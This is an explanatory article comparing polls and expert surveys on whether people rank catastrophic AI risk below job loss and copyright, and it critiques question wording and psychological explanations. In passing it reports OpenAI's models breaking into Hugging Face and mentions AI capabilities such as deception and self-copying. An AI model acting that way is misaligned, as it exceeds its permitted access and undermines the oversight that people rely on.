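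Some pollsters had a clear stake in the subject by 2023. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, says it was founded to promote oversight of potentially catastrophic AI. Its first release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, reported that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 76% believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The words "could" and "eventually" make these statements weak enough that a person who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, some time in the next thousand years, can agree with both.

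Two polls later, in September 2023, the AI Policy Institute appeared to test priorities directly. In *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 46% of voters preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats" and 22% on "weaker known near term threats". A campaigner could easily summarise this as voters caring more about catastrophe than about present harms, by two to one.

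But the wording of the choice strongly favors one answer. The near-term threats are described as "weaker", so people who trusted the description had a good reason to put them second. The wording didn't mention jobs, copyright or extinction. A critic who asked voters to choose between "serious harms happening now" and "speculative future threats" might get the opposite result, which would be no better as evidence. The other 32% of voters chose neither option or gave no opinion.

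The institute had also said that public discussion was focused on AI taking jobs, and that it would instead focus on preventing catastrophe and extinction. Its question seemed to support that priority. The institute's sponsorship makes the wording more important to check, but it doesn't make the data worthless, since YouGov carried out the interviews and the institute published its full results.

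The same caution applies to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports that voters want companies to build the most powerful AI only if people can shut it down and keep it under control. The institute campaigns on AI, and its question is easy to agree with because few people would choose AI that can't be shut down. But the institute is probably right about what the public wants, since AP-NORC, which has no such campaign, also found that about eight in ten people favour human control.

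### Few people put AI at the top of their list

The strongest evidence that the public doesn't prioritise catastrophe comes from polls that ask which political issues matter most. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely but still left AI out of their top two.

Overall, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2% of voters thought so and also put AI in their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked at least two other issues above AI. Most of the 6% who did prioritise AI were probably worried about something other than extinction, or at least didn't think extinction was likely. Rounding makes these small percentages imprecise, but it can't explain such a large gap between the share who thought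 extinction likely when asked and the share who prioritised AI.

The Argument's headline says that these voters "don't care", which is one possible explanation. AI may also have come third on their list, or they may have doubted that either party would do anything about it, or had more urgent concerns, such as paying the rent. Theusch told the Associated Press that he had no way to control what happened with AI. A person who feels that way might worry a good deal about it and still vote on other issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, an idea that psychologists have tested in other ways.

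The 6% also covers every concern about AI, including job loss, so it can't show that voters care more about jobs than catastrophe. Someone afraid of losing a job to a chatbot might name the economy or unemployment instead of AI, and the poll would then not count their top worry as one about AI. Catastrophic misalignment has no such alternative category, which may make it look less important by comparison.

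AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1% of Americans called AI the most important political issue in 2023. The Argument's figure is 6%, but its respondents could name two issues, so some of the increase may come from the question. AI Impacts' review also found that people more readily named automation, misinformation and surveillance as downsides of AI than loss of control.

AI also ranked low when Rethink Priorities asked only about causes of human extinction. Just 4% of respondents picked AI as the most likely cause, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. People who picked another cause can still fear AI. Someone who gives nuclear war a 30% chance of causing extinction and AI a 20% chance would pick nuclear war and be very frightened of both.

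The group also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. It had avoided asking how "concerned" people were about extinction, because the answers could mix likelihood, severity and anxiety. The daily-worry question is clearer. It also covers all of AI's negative effects, so in April 2023 most people weren't worrying much about job loss in their daily lives either.

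### What would people give up for safety?

A poll question tests people's concern better when it mentions a downside. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

People are less united about stopping AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. CBS found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people seem willing to accept a pause when asked about one, but prefer a slowdown when they can choose it.

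These questions still involve only a vague sacrifice, and most respondents won't have thought about which medicine or product might arrive later if AI development slowed. Support for a slowdown is good evidence that people take AI's dangers seriously, but it doesn't show which danger they have in mind. A truck driver might support slower development mainly to keep his job for a few more years, while his sister supports it because she fears extinction, and both would give the same answer.

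### Distrusting the companies without dismissing the warnings

If the public thought talk of extinction was a sales pitch, people who distrust AI companies ought to reject it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%.

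The industry does slightly better on other questions. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but that includes any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* describes a Pew study in which 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 44% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to develop AI in the public's interest. Trust has probably fallen since then, though "tech companies" is a broader and perhaps more favorable term than "the leaders of AI companies".

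Despite this distrust, only 26% of people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% of Americans must be in both groups. People can distrust AI companies without dismissing the warnings as marketing, since someone who thinks a company is greedy and careless has more reason to worry about what it is building.

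### Is "dismissal" the right word?

None of these pollsters asked people to rank job loss, the unlicensed use of creative work and catastrophe together. The AP-NORC and Australian lists included jobs and either control or catastrophe, but their results didn't include creators' rights. Annenberg asked about jobs and, in a different month, about the creative arts, which 43% thought AI would harm. It didn't ask about catastrophe. Anthropic had a list of 20 harms, and the ones it names don't include copying creative work. A pollster could compare all three by asking the same people how likely and how bad each harm would be, then having them divide a fixed number of points among the three.

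Existing polls suggest that about a quarter of Americans dismiss catastrophic risk from AI, so the claim that the public dismisses it is not true of most people. In September 2026, 22% of Americans told Politico that AI posed a very small risk or none to humanity, and 25% told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Most people think the danger is possible, worry about it when asked and support rules to reduce it, but name other issues as more important to their vote.

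Whether people rank loss of control below job loss is less certain. Americans ranked it lower by a clear margin in late 2025, when Anthropic asked what worried them personally. They ranked the two equally in September 2026, when AP-NORC asked what the government should do, and Australians put catastrophic outcomes first in 2024. The Anthropic result supports the claim that the public cares more about jobs, but no good poll supports the claim that the public wants politicians to concentrate on jobs instead of control.

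## Why do nearer harms feel more pressing?

When Anthropic asked Americans what worried them personally, job loss came well ahead of rogue AI. According to some explanations, people misjudge catastrophe because it is distant, frightening or hard to picture. According to others, people aren't making a mistake, and may think catastrophe is unlikely or see more that they can do about their jobs. None of these explanations depends on worry about one danger reducing worry about another, an idea that Hoes and Gilardi tested separately.

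### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, blame the weak public response to extinction warnings on three psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested which subjects would move people to act. It used 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. A message scored well if people picked it as strongest more often than as weakest.

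Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

Because the survey used forced choices, it shows how the messages rank but not how strongly each one moved people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could affect the result for the whole theme. An unpopular message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real lowered the result for mental health, and clumsy wording could have hurt existential risk in the same way. Copyright wasn't among the themes. The survey also came before the hacking incidents and resignations of 2026, which may have changed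 how people respond to the subject.

Trippenbach and colleagues had a practical purpose. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches which groups of people are likely to take civic action on AI. They recommend talking less about extinction, as many critics of the warnings do, but for nearly the opposite reason. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they hope public pressure over jobs and children will produce safety tests, audits and liability rules that could later guard against catastrophe too.

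Their test measured what people said would move them to act, not what they believe. A woman may be convinced that AI could wipe out humanity but think a petition about it is pointless, and still write to her representative about a chatbot she thinks is unlikely to harm her son. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

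The test also can't show why jobs did better. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological mechanisms they describe apply to AI. Much of the evidence for these and other explanations comes from research on topics other than AI.

| Explanation | Where the main evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe feels distant | Climate change and other policy risks; for AI, only forecasts of job loss |
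| People avoid thoughts of death | Reminders of death in general |
| People underestimate exponential growth | Covid-19 |
| People are insensitive to the number of victims | Human extinction from any cause |
| People have no personal contact with the danger | Memory experiments; for AI, only indirect tests |
| People think catastrophe is too unlikely to come first | Human extinction from any cause |
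| People distrust those who warn of it | AI, in focus groups |
| People see nothing they can do about it | Human extinction from any cause |
| Jobs and copyright offer ways to act | No direct test; related European research on AI and jobs |
| Dread exaggerates catastrophe | A review of anxiety about AI |
| Films exaggerate catastrophe | Opinions about autonomous weapons |
| Alarming news exaggerates catastrophe | AI |

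### Catastrophe as something far away

*Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* describes four ways an event can feel distant: it may be far off in time, happen somewhere else, happen to other people, or seem unlikely. People who imagine losing a job next month can picture a mortgage payment and an awkward conversation at home, but they can picture very little when they imagine losing control of AI in 2045, even if they think it likely.

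Climate researchers disagree about whether making a danger feel closer changes what people do. The same paper finds little evidence that this works on its own. But *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 ways of changing opinions about climate change. An exercise that made climate change feel closer did the most to convince people that it threatens society.

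*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people worked with an AI program to write personal stories about a long-term risk. One experiment concerned science funding and the other satellite security. In both, the risk felt much closer to them than to people who wrote about something unrelated, by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Attitudes to satellite policy shifted by 0.67 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding policy shifted by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance. Making a risk feel close therefore doesn't reliably change what people want done about it.

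The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing jobs to AI when the losses are forecast to come sooner. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their experiment with 2,440 American adults, some of whom read that AI would replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the dates made people more willing to support measures such as retraining or a universal basic income.

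Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away, so disbelief is a plausible explanation. They asked about jobs, and a nearer date might have more effect on opinions about extinction. Even so, their experiment is the most direct test of how distance affects opinions about AI, and it gives the theory little support.

### Turning away from death

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs or avoiding the subject. *Coping with mortality salience* describes research in which signs of a terrorist attack raised people's anxiety about death and led them to avoid information. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a warning like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then provoke the same defence.

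The theory has a mixed record. *Many Labs 4* (2019) tested one of its classic findings on 2,220 people at 21 laboratories and could not reproduce it. *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (2025) had more success with a different finding, showing with 3,447 people at 22 laboratories that a reminder can bring death to mind. That is only the first step in the theory, since someone can think about death without rejecting the message that prompted the thought.

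*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews more than 600 studies of how people respond to reminders of death. Some seem to have found real effects, but most had too few participants, and many of the effects may be spurious. The review advises researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, so the reminders would account for roughly 3% of the variation in people's responses.

The message test doesn't fit this explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably make people think of death too, but they did better than messages about inequality. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants who worried about children repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

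*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of audience members at Harvard before and after a talk and a two-sided discussion about AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people new to the subject changed their estimates most. If talk of extinction usually made people defensive, the newcomers should have resisted it. However, people who avoid thinking about death would probably have stayed at home, so these results don't show how common that reaction is.

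### Growth that people underestimate

Suppose an AI agent can complete a one-hour task today and a two-hour task seven months from now. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every seven months will predict a six-hour task after 35 months. If the length doubles every seven months instead, the agent will be able to complete a 32-hour task by then. People who expect the steady hourly gain will think a dangerous system is further off than it is.

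The best evidence that this mistake affects what people support comes from the pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people imagined the virus spreading at a steady rate, and that correcting them made them more willing to support distancing. Knowing about the mistake isn't enough to prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reported that more than 80% of participants expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, and then underestimated it themselves. They did better when the researchers described growth in doubling times instead of daily percentages.

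*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. If capabilities double every seven months, they more than triple in a year, and the paper warns that politicians may underestimate how disruptive this will be. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute the premise of steady doubling. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the data on task length and found that growth had already stopped speeding up. They offered this as a reason to distrust confident forecasts, not as a forecast of their own. AI has advanced so quickly since they wrote in February 2026 that an early slowdown is now harder to defend, but they are right that people who expect slower growth aren't necessarily getting the arithmetic wrong.

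Underestimating how fast AI is improving doesn't explain why people worry more about job loss than about catastrophe. Someone who makes that mistake should also underestimate how soon AI will take over office work, so it could make them too calm about both dangers.

### Eight billion deaths and one million

A disaster that kills a thousand times as many people doesn't feel a thousand times worse. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, and it could make extinction seem only somewhat worse than much smaller disasters. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most wanted to prevent human extinction, but they did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover.

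In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tried to make people more sensitive to scale. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it made no detectable difference when people chose between spending on extinction and spending on problems such as healthcare and homelessness.

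In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Most participants learned the method, but their priorities stayed the same. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

So people don't seem to base their priorities on a faulty calculation. They may decide in some other way, or care more about people who are suffering now. These studies covered extinction from any cause, with AI, nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics as examples, so the answers might differ for AI alone.

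### A danger that nobody has met

People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this puts warnings about AI takeover at a disadvantage, because no one has lived through anything similar. They point out that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence the public, and suggest that this was because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

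Google searches fit the idea that nearer harms feel more pressing. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the news covered particular deaths. Voters' opinions on automation also fit. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

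However, people can care about a risk that doesn't threaten them personally. In the message test, messages about jobs and children did best among people aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably finished both working and raising children. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren. That is still a personal connection, but people could feel the same connection to a catastrophe that might kill their grandchildren.

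A real example may be enough to make a harm feel pressing, even without a personal connection. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August where a consultancy recorded conservatives' and liberals' reactions to messages about AI. The first version based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophe plausible. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

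Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, and it published no numbers for the size of the change. The second version also included other new material, so the incident may not have caused the whole change. If the incident did persuade people, they weren't necessarily biased, because it is relevant evidence about whether something worse could happen.

### Reasons that involve no mistake

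People can rank catastrophe below job loss simply because they think it is much less likely. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but would make preventing it the top priority only if the chance were at least 30%. For 71% of participants, the probability they required was higher than the one they expected, so not making prevention the top priority was consistent with their own standards. Chinese participants gave higher medians, 15% and 40%, but followed the same pattern.

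A threshold of 30% is high, and many experts on extinction would set it far lower. But people who choose a high threshold aren't dismissing the danger. The median answer among the Americans surveyed was that the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, compared with the 2% they believed it was already spending.

Others doubt the people giving the warnings. It is sensible to be wary when a chief executive calls the product he sells dangerous, and warnings from three chief executives did not persuade the conservatives in the first Engagious groups. Distrust can't be the only explanation, though, since most Americans distrust AI leaders but don't think the warnings are a marketing stunt. Engagious also removed the executives at the same time as it added the Hugging Face story, so it can't tell whether conservatives needed a better example or a better messenger.

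Someone may also believe the warnings but think they can do nothing about them. Few people seem to think humanity as a whole is helpless, since 92% of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues asked thought it could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. But when another group rated who could make a meaningful difference, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.8 and ordinary citizens only 3.0. People who think only governments can prevent catastrophe may reasonably spend their time on something else.

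People have more ways to act on job loss and copyright than on catastrophic misalignment. A call-centre worker can join a union, which can bargain over the use of chatbots. A novelist whose book a company copied can sue, and thousands of authors have won money that way. Both can ask a candidate for a specific law. No union contract or class action exists for a future loss of human control. If people give priority to problems they can influence, even someone who thinks catastrophe would be worse would likely put jobs and copyright first.

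The evidence for this is mixed, because people who have unions and elections available may not feel able to use them. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports on survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. The more strongly people believed that AI destroys jobs, the less they took part in political debate about technology.

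People also support action on catastrophe when offered a specific measure. The Engagious groups backed six policies, including a way to switch AI off in a crisis and a duty to report worrying incidents, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. A researcher could test this explanation by telling half of a sample about a concrete way to reduce the risk, then asking everyone to rank catastrophe against job loss.

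### What could make catastrophe loom too large?

Some biases instead make catastrophe feel more pressing. Dread, for example, can lead people to pay little attention to how unlikely a horrible outcome is. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, links fear of an AI catastrophe to a habit of expecting the worst and a low tolerance of uncertainty. It adds that imagined scenarios, news stories and experts' warnings can strengthen the fear in people who have had no bad experience with AI. The review describes how such anxiety might arise, but doesn't measure how much of the public's concern comes from it.

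Films may be another cause. Two of the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues collected argued that a century of stories about robot uprisings has led people to see a takeover as the natural next step. Journalists have helped keep those stories in mind. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the group's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

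But when researchers asked Americans why they feared letting machines decide whom to kill, most gave moral or tactical reasons and only a few mentioned science fiction, according to Good Authority, a political-science website. People may not know what has influenced them, so this is only moderate evidence against the idea that films shape these fears. Films could also make catastrophe harder to take seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots and charismatic heroes make a takeover look like a superhero story.

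*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of alarming news by giving 97 Americans three published articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared it to nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers changed little, if at all. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading.

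Hou and colleagues also tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, makes people misjudge it. They gave 718 other people neutral articles, some with such language and some without, and found little difference in their opinions, including those on loss of control. But each session took about 40 minutes, so the experiment couldn't detect an effect that builds up over years of reading headlines.

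## Do experts rank the risks differently from the public?

Two teams that published expert surveys in 2026 asked different questions of different kinds of expert, and their results seem to contradict each other. In March, a team at University College London (UCL) reported that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In June, a panel of specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI within five years at 9%, even if companies and governments took sensible precautions. The June figure depends on a very broad definition of catastrophe.

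### A panel of 272 specialists

The 9% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. This study held rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

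For each of 24 risks, each expert on the panel spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who expected severe harm but saw some chance of catastrophe might put 60 points on "severe", 10 on "catastrophic" and 30 on the lower levels. The average number of points on "catastrophic" became the panel's probability of catastrophe by late 2030.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", no one took new precautions against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so one expert may have pictured better safety tests while another pictured a powerful regulator.

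The panel estimated that misalignment had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and a 9% chance with mitigation. It gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance with mitigation. Its highest estimates under business as usual were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and both fell to 12% with mitigation.

Copyright had no category of its own. The nearest was "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which covers AI that reproduces human creativity and disrupts creative industries. Its probability with mitigation must have been between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed above 5% and it wasn't among the five that stayed above 10%. The category includes an illustrator's loss of commissions to an image generator, but not a novelist's objection that a company copied her book without asking.

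The gap between 9% and 11% is too small to show that the panel feared unemployment more. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the two figures come from different groups, with 125 people claiming expertise in misalignment and 66 in inequality and unemployment. The margins of error for the five risks the panel rated most severe were roughly 4 to 7 points either way.

Misalignment also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-copying and can cause harm through misuse, accident or misalignment. An expert who feared losing control of AI could have put points on "catastrophic" for both. Panellists also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. An average of 9% could come from ten people all saying 9%, or from nine saying zero and one saying 90%. Some panellists thought misalignment was implausible with current systems, while others thought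 it unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened.

Saeri and colleagues also showed all the experts the full list and asked which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Neither misalignment nor unemployment made the top five. With 24 risks and three choices each, an even spread would have given every risk 12.5%, so the experts chose some risks more often than others but were far from agreeing on one.

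### One million deaths or $100 billion

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. It also counted if it met any of eight other criteria, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad implies a value of $100,000 per death.

Governments put a much higher value on preventing a death than the Delphi scale implies. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of more than $13 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth the cost. At $13 million per death, losing $100 billion would be about as bad as 7,700 deaths, and a million deaths would be as bad as losing $13 trillion. British officials use around £2 million, which is still more than twenty times what the Delphi scale implies. The comparison is rough because these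 values are based on what people will give up for a small reduction in risk and are not the price of a life.

Saeri and colleagues' scale would give inconsistent rates for converting casualties into dollars, though they did not intend it for that use. The top of the "severe" level pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The next level down pairs 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million each. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not match across types of harm. They first set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, then raised it after people who tested the survey said it was too low. This left a gap, so a $50 billion loss fits no level.

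This definition lets purely economic harm count as a catastrophe. If AI pushed a million workers into jobs that pay $20,000 a year less, they would lose a total of $100 billion over five years without anyone dying. That is about a thousandth of the world's annual output. But the scale also describes this level as "economic collapse", so experts who relied on the description probably imagined something much worse than experts who relied on the number. The 11% for inequality and unemployment is therefore not an 11% chance of mass death, or even necessarily of a depression.

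The 9% for misalignment has the same problem. If AI agents made expensive mistakes at thousands of companies, they could do $100 billion of damage without escaping anyone's control. This would count as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale, but it wouldn't be catastrophic misalignment. Even the fourth of Carlsmith's six steps involves ten times as much damage. So the 9% doesn't support Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the death of all humans within ten years. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

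On this scale, the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors would count as "severe", one level below catastrophic.

It is also unclear how much of the harm experts attributed to AI. One panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only harm that would not have happened without AI. A reader of *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a summary by one of the study's designers, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered every source of risk. If they wouldn't, he suggested, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway.

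Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and MIT Sloan's summary repeats the point. But the frameworks Saeri and colleagues cite are American guidelines for dams, where the main concern is people drowning. Anyone applying those limits to AI needs to know how many of the experts were thinking of deaths rather than financial losses.

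### Experts expect job losses but mind them less

The Delphi panel had no matching sample of the public, but other researchers have asked experts and the public the same questions. In 2025, Pew published surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. 56% of the adults were highly concerned about AI leading to job loss, compared with 25% of the experts. The percentages appear in podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society.

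A German study suggests that experts do not expect fewer jobs to disappear than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years. People rated how likely each one was, and how positive or negative it would be if it happened. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 (will not happen, or very negative) to +100 (will happen, or very positive).

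| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 | −18 | −9 | −28 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

The experts thought widespread job loss from AI slightly more likely than the public did, but on average they considered it neither good nor bad, while the public considered it clearly bad. Pew's experts may also have been less concerned because job loss bothered them less, rather than because they doubted it would happen. They may have been thinking of an end to tedious work rather than of lost salaries. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies covered different countries and asked different questions.

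The public and the experts differed widely on how likely catastrophe is. The public leaned towards thinking that people will lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts leaned towards thinking they won't. Both groups considered the destruction of humanity less likely than a loss of control, but the experts were far more confident that it wouldn't happen.

These ratings need to be treated with caution, though. Each person saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so on average only about 25 experts rated each one. The German public also gave AI that supervises our private lives a value of −51, worse than AI that destroys humanity. Few people can really prefer extinction to surveillance, so this result supports Brauner and colleagues' view that their method captures quick emotional reactions more than careful judgement.

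An earlier American study found a similar gap over catastrophe. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Voters thought the risks in general were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and existential risks in particular more likely. Voters also wanted slower AI development.

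Voters and experts disagreed more about how dangerous AI is overall than about which of its risks is greater. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. Their results predate the AI agents of 2026 and the incidents those agents caused.

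### Where the 3% comes from

The claim that only 3% of AI researchers name existential risk comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The UCL team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. It received 3,718 answers and gave each one up to three labels by hand.

| Label | Share of answers |
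|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Training data | 1.1% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The question allowed only one worry, so the website Intelligibberish misread the result in its headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. By the same reasoning, only 7% of researchers worry about jobs and 1% about training data. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, made a similar leap in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that the survey "suggests not".

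This is wrong, because other results from the survey show that researchers can feel strongly about copyright, and agree with the public about it, without putting it first. Hardly anyone named training data as their top worry, but only a quarter of the researchers thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. Of those in academia, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator, as did 43% of those in industry. In an earlier British poll, 37% of the public took the same view and 25% didn't know. Excluding the don't-knows, about half of each group wanted permission to be compulsory.

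The 3.4% also leaves out closely related answers. One, labelled "alignment and control", was about making important decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". Another, labelled "disempowerment", described people losing power as AI systems become more capable. Together with existential risk, these labels cover up to 8.4% of answers, about as many as mentioned jobs. Some of the alignment answers were probably about everyday failures, so the share worried most about catastrophic misalignment lies between 3.4% and 8.4%.

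Direct questions produce much more alarming numbers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, using several versions of a question about the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, the median answer was 5% for most versions and 10% for one, so at least half the researchers gave 5% or more.

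Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose Hana, who works on image recognition, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 95% chance that it will fill the internet with convincing lies. Asked what worries her most, she would say misinformation. If a hundred researchers like Hana took both surveys, UCL would report that none of them named existential risk, and Grace would report a median extinction probability of 5%.

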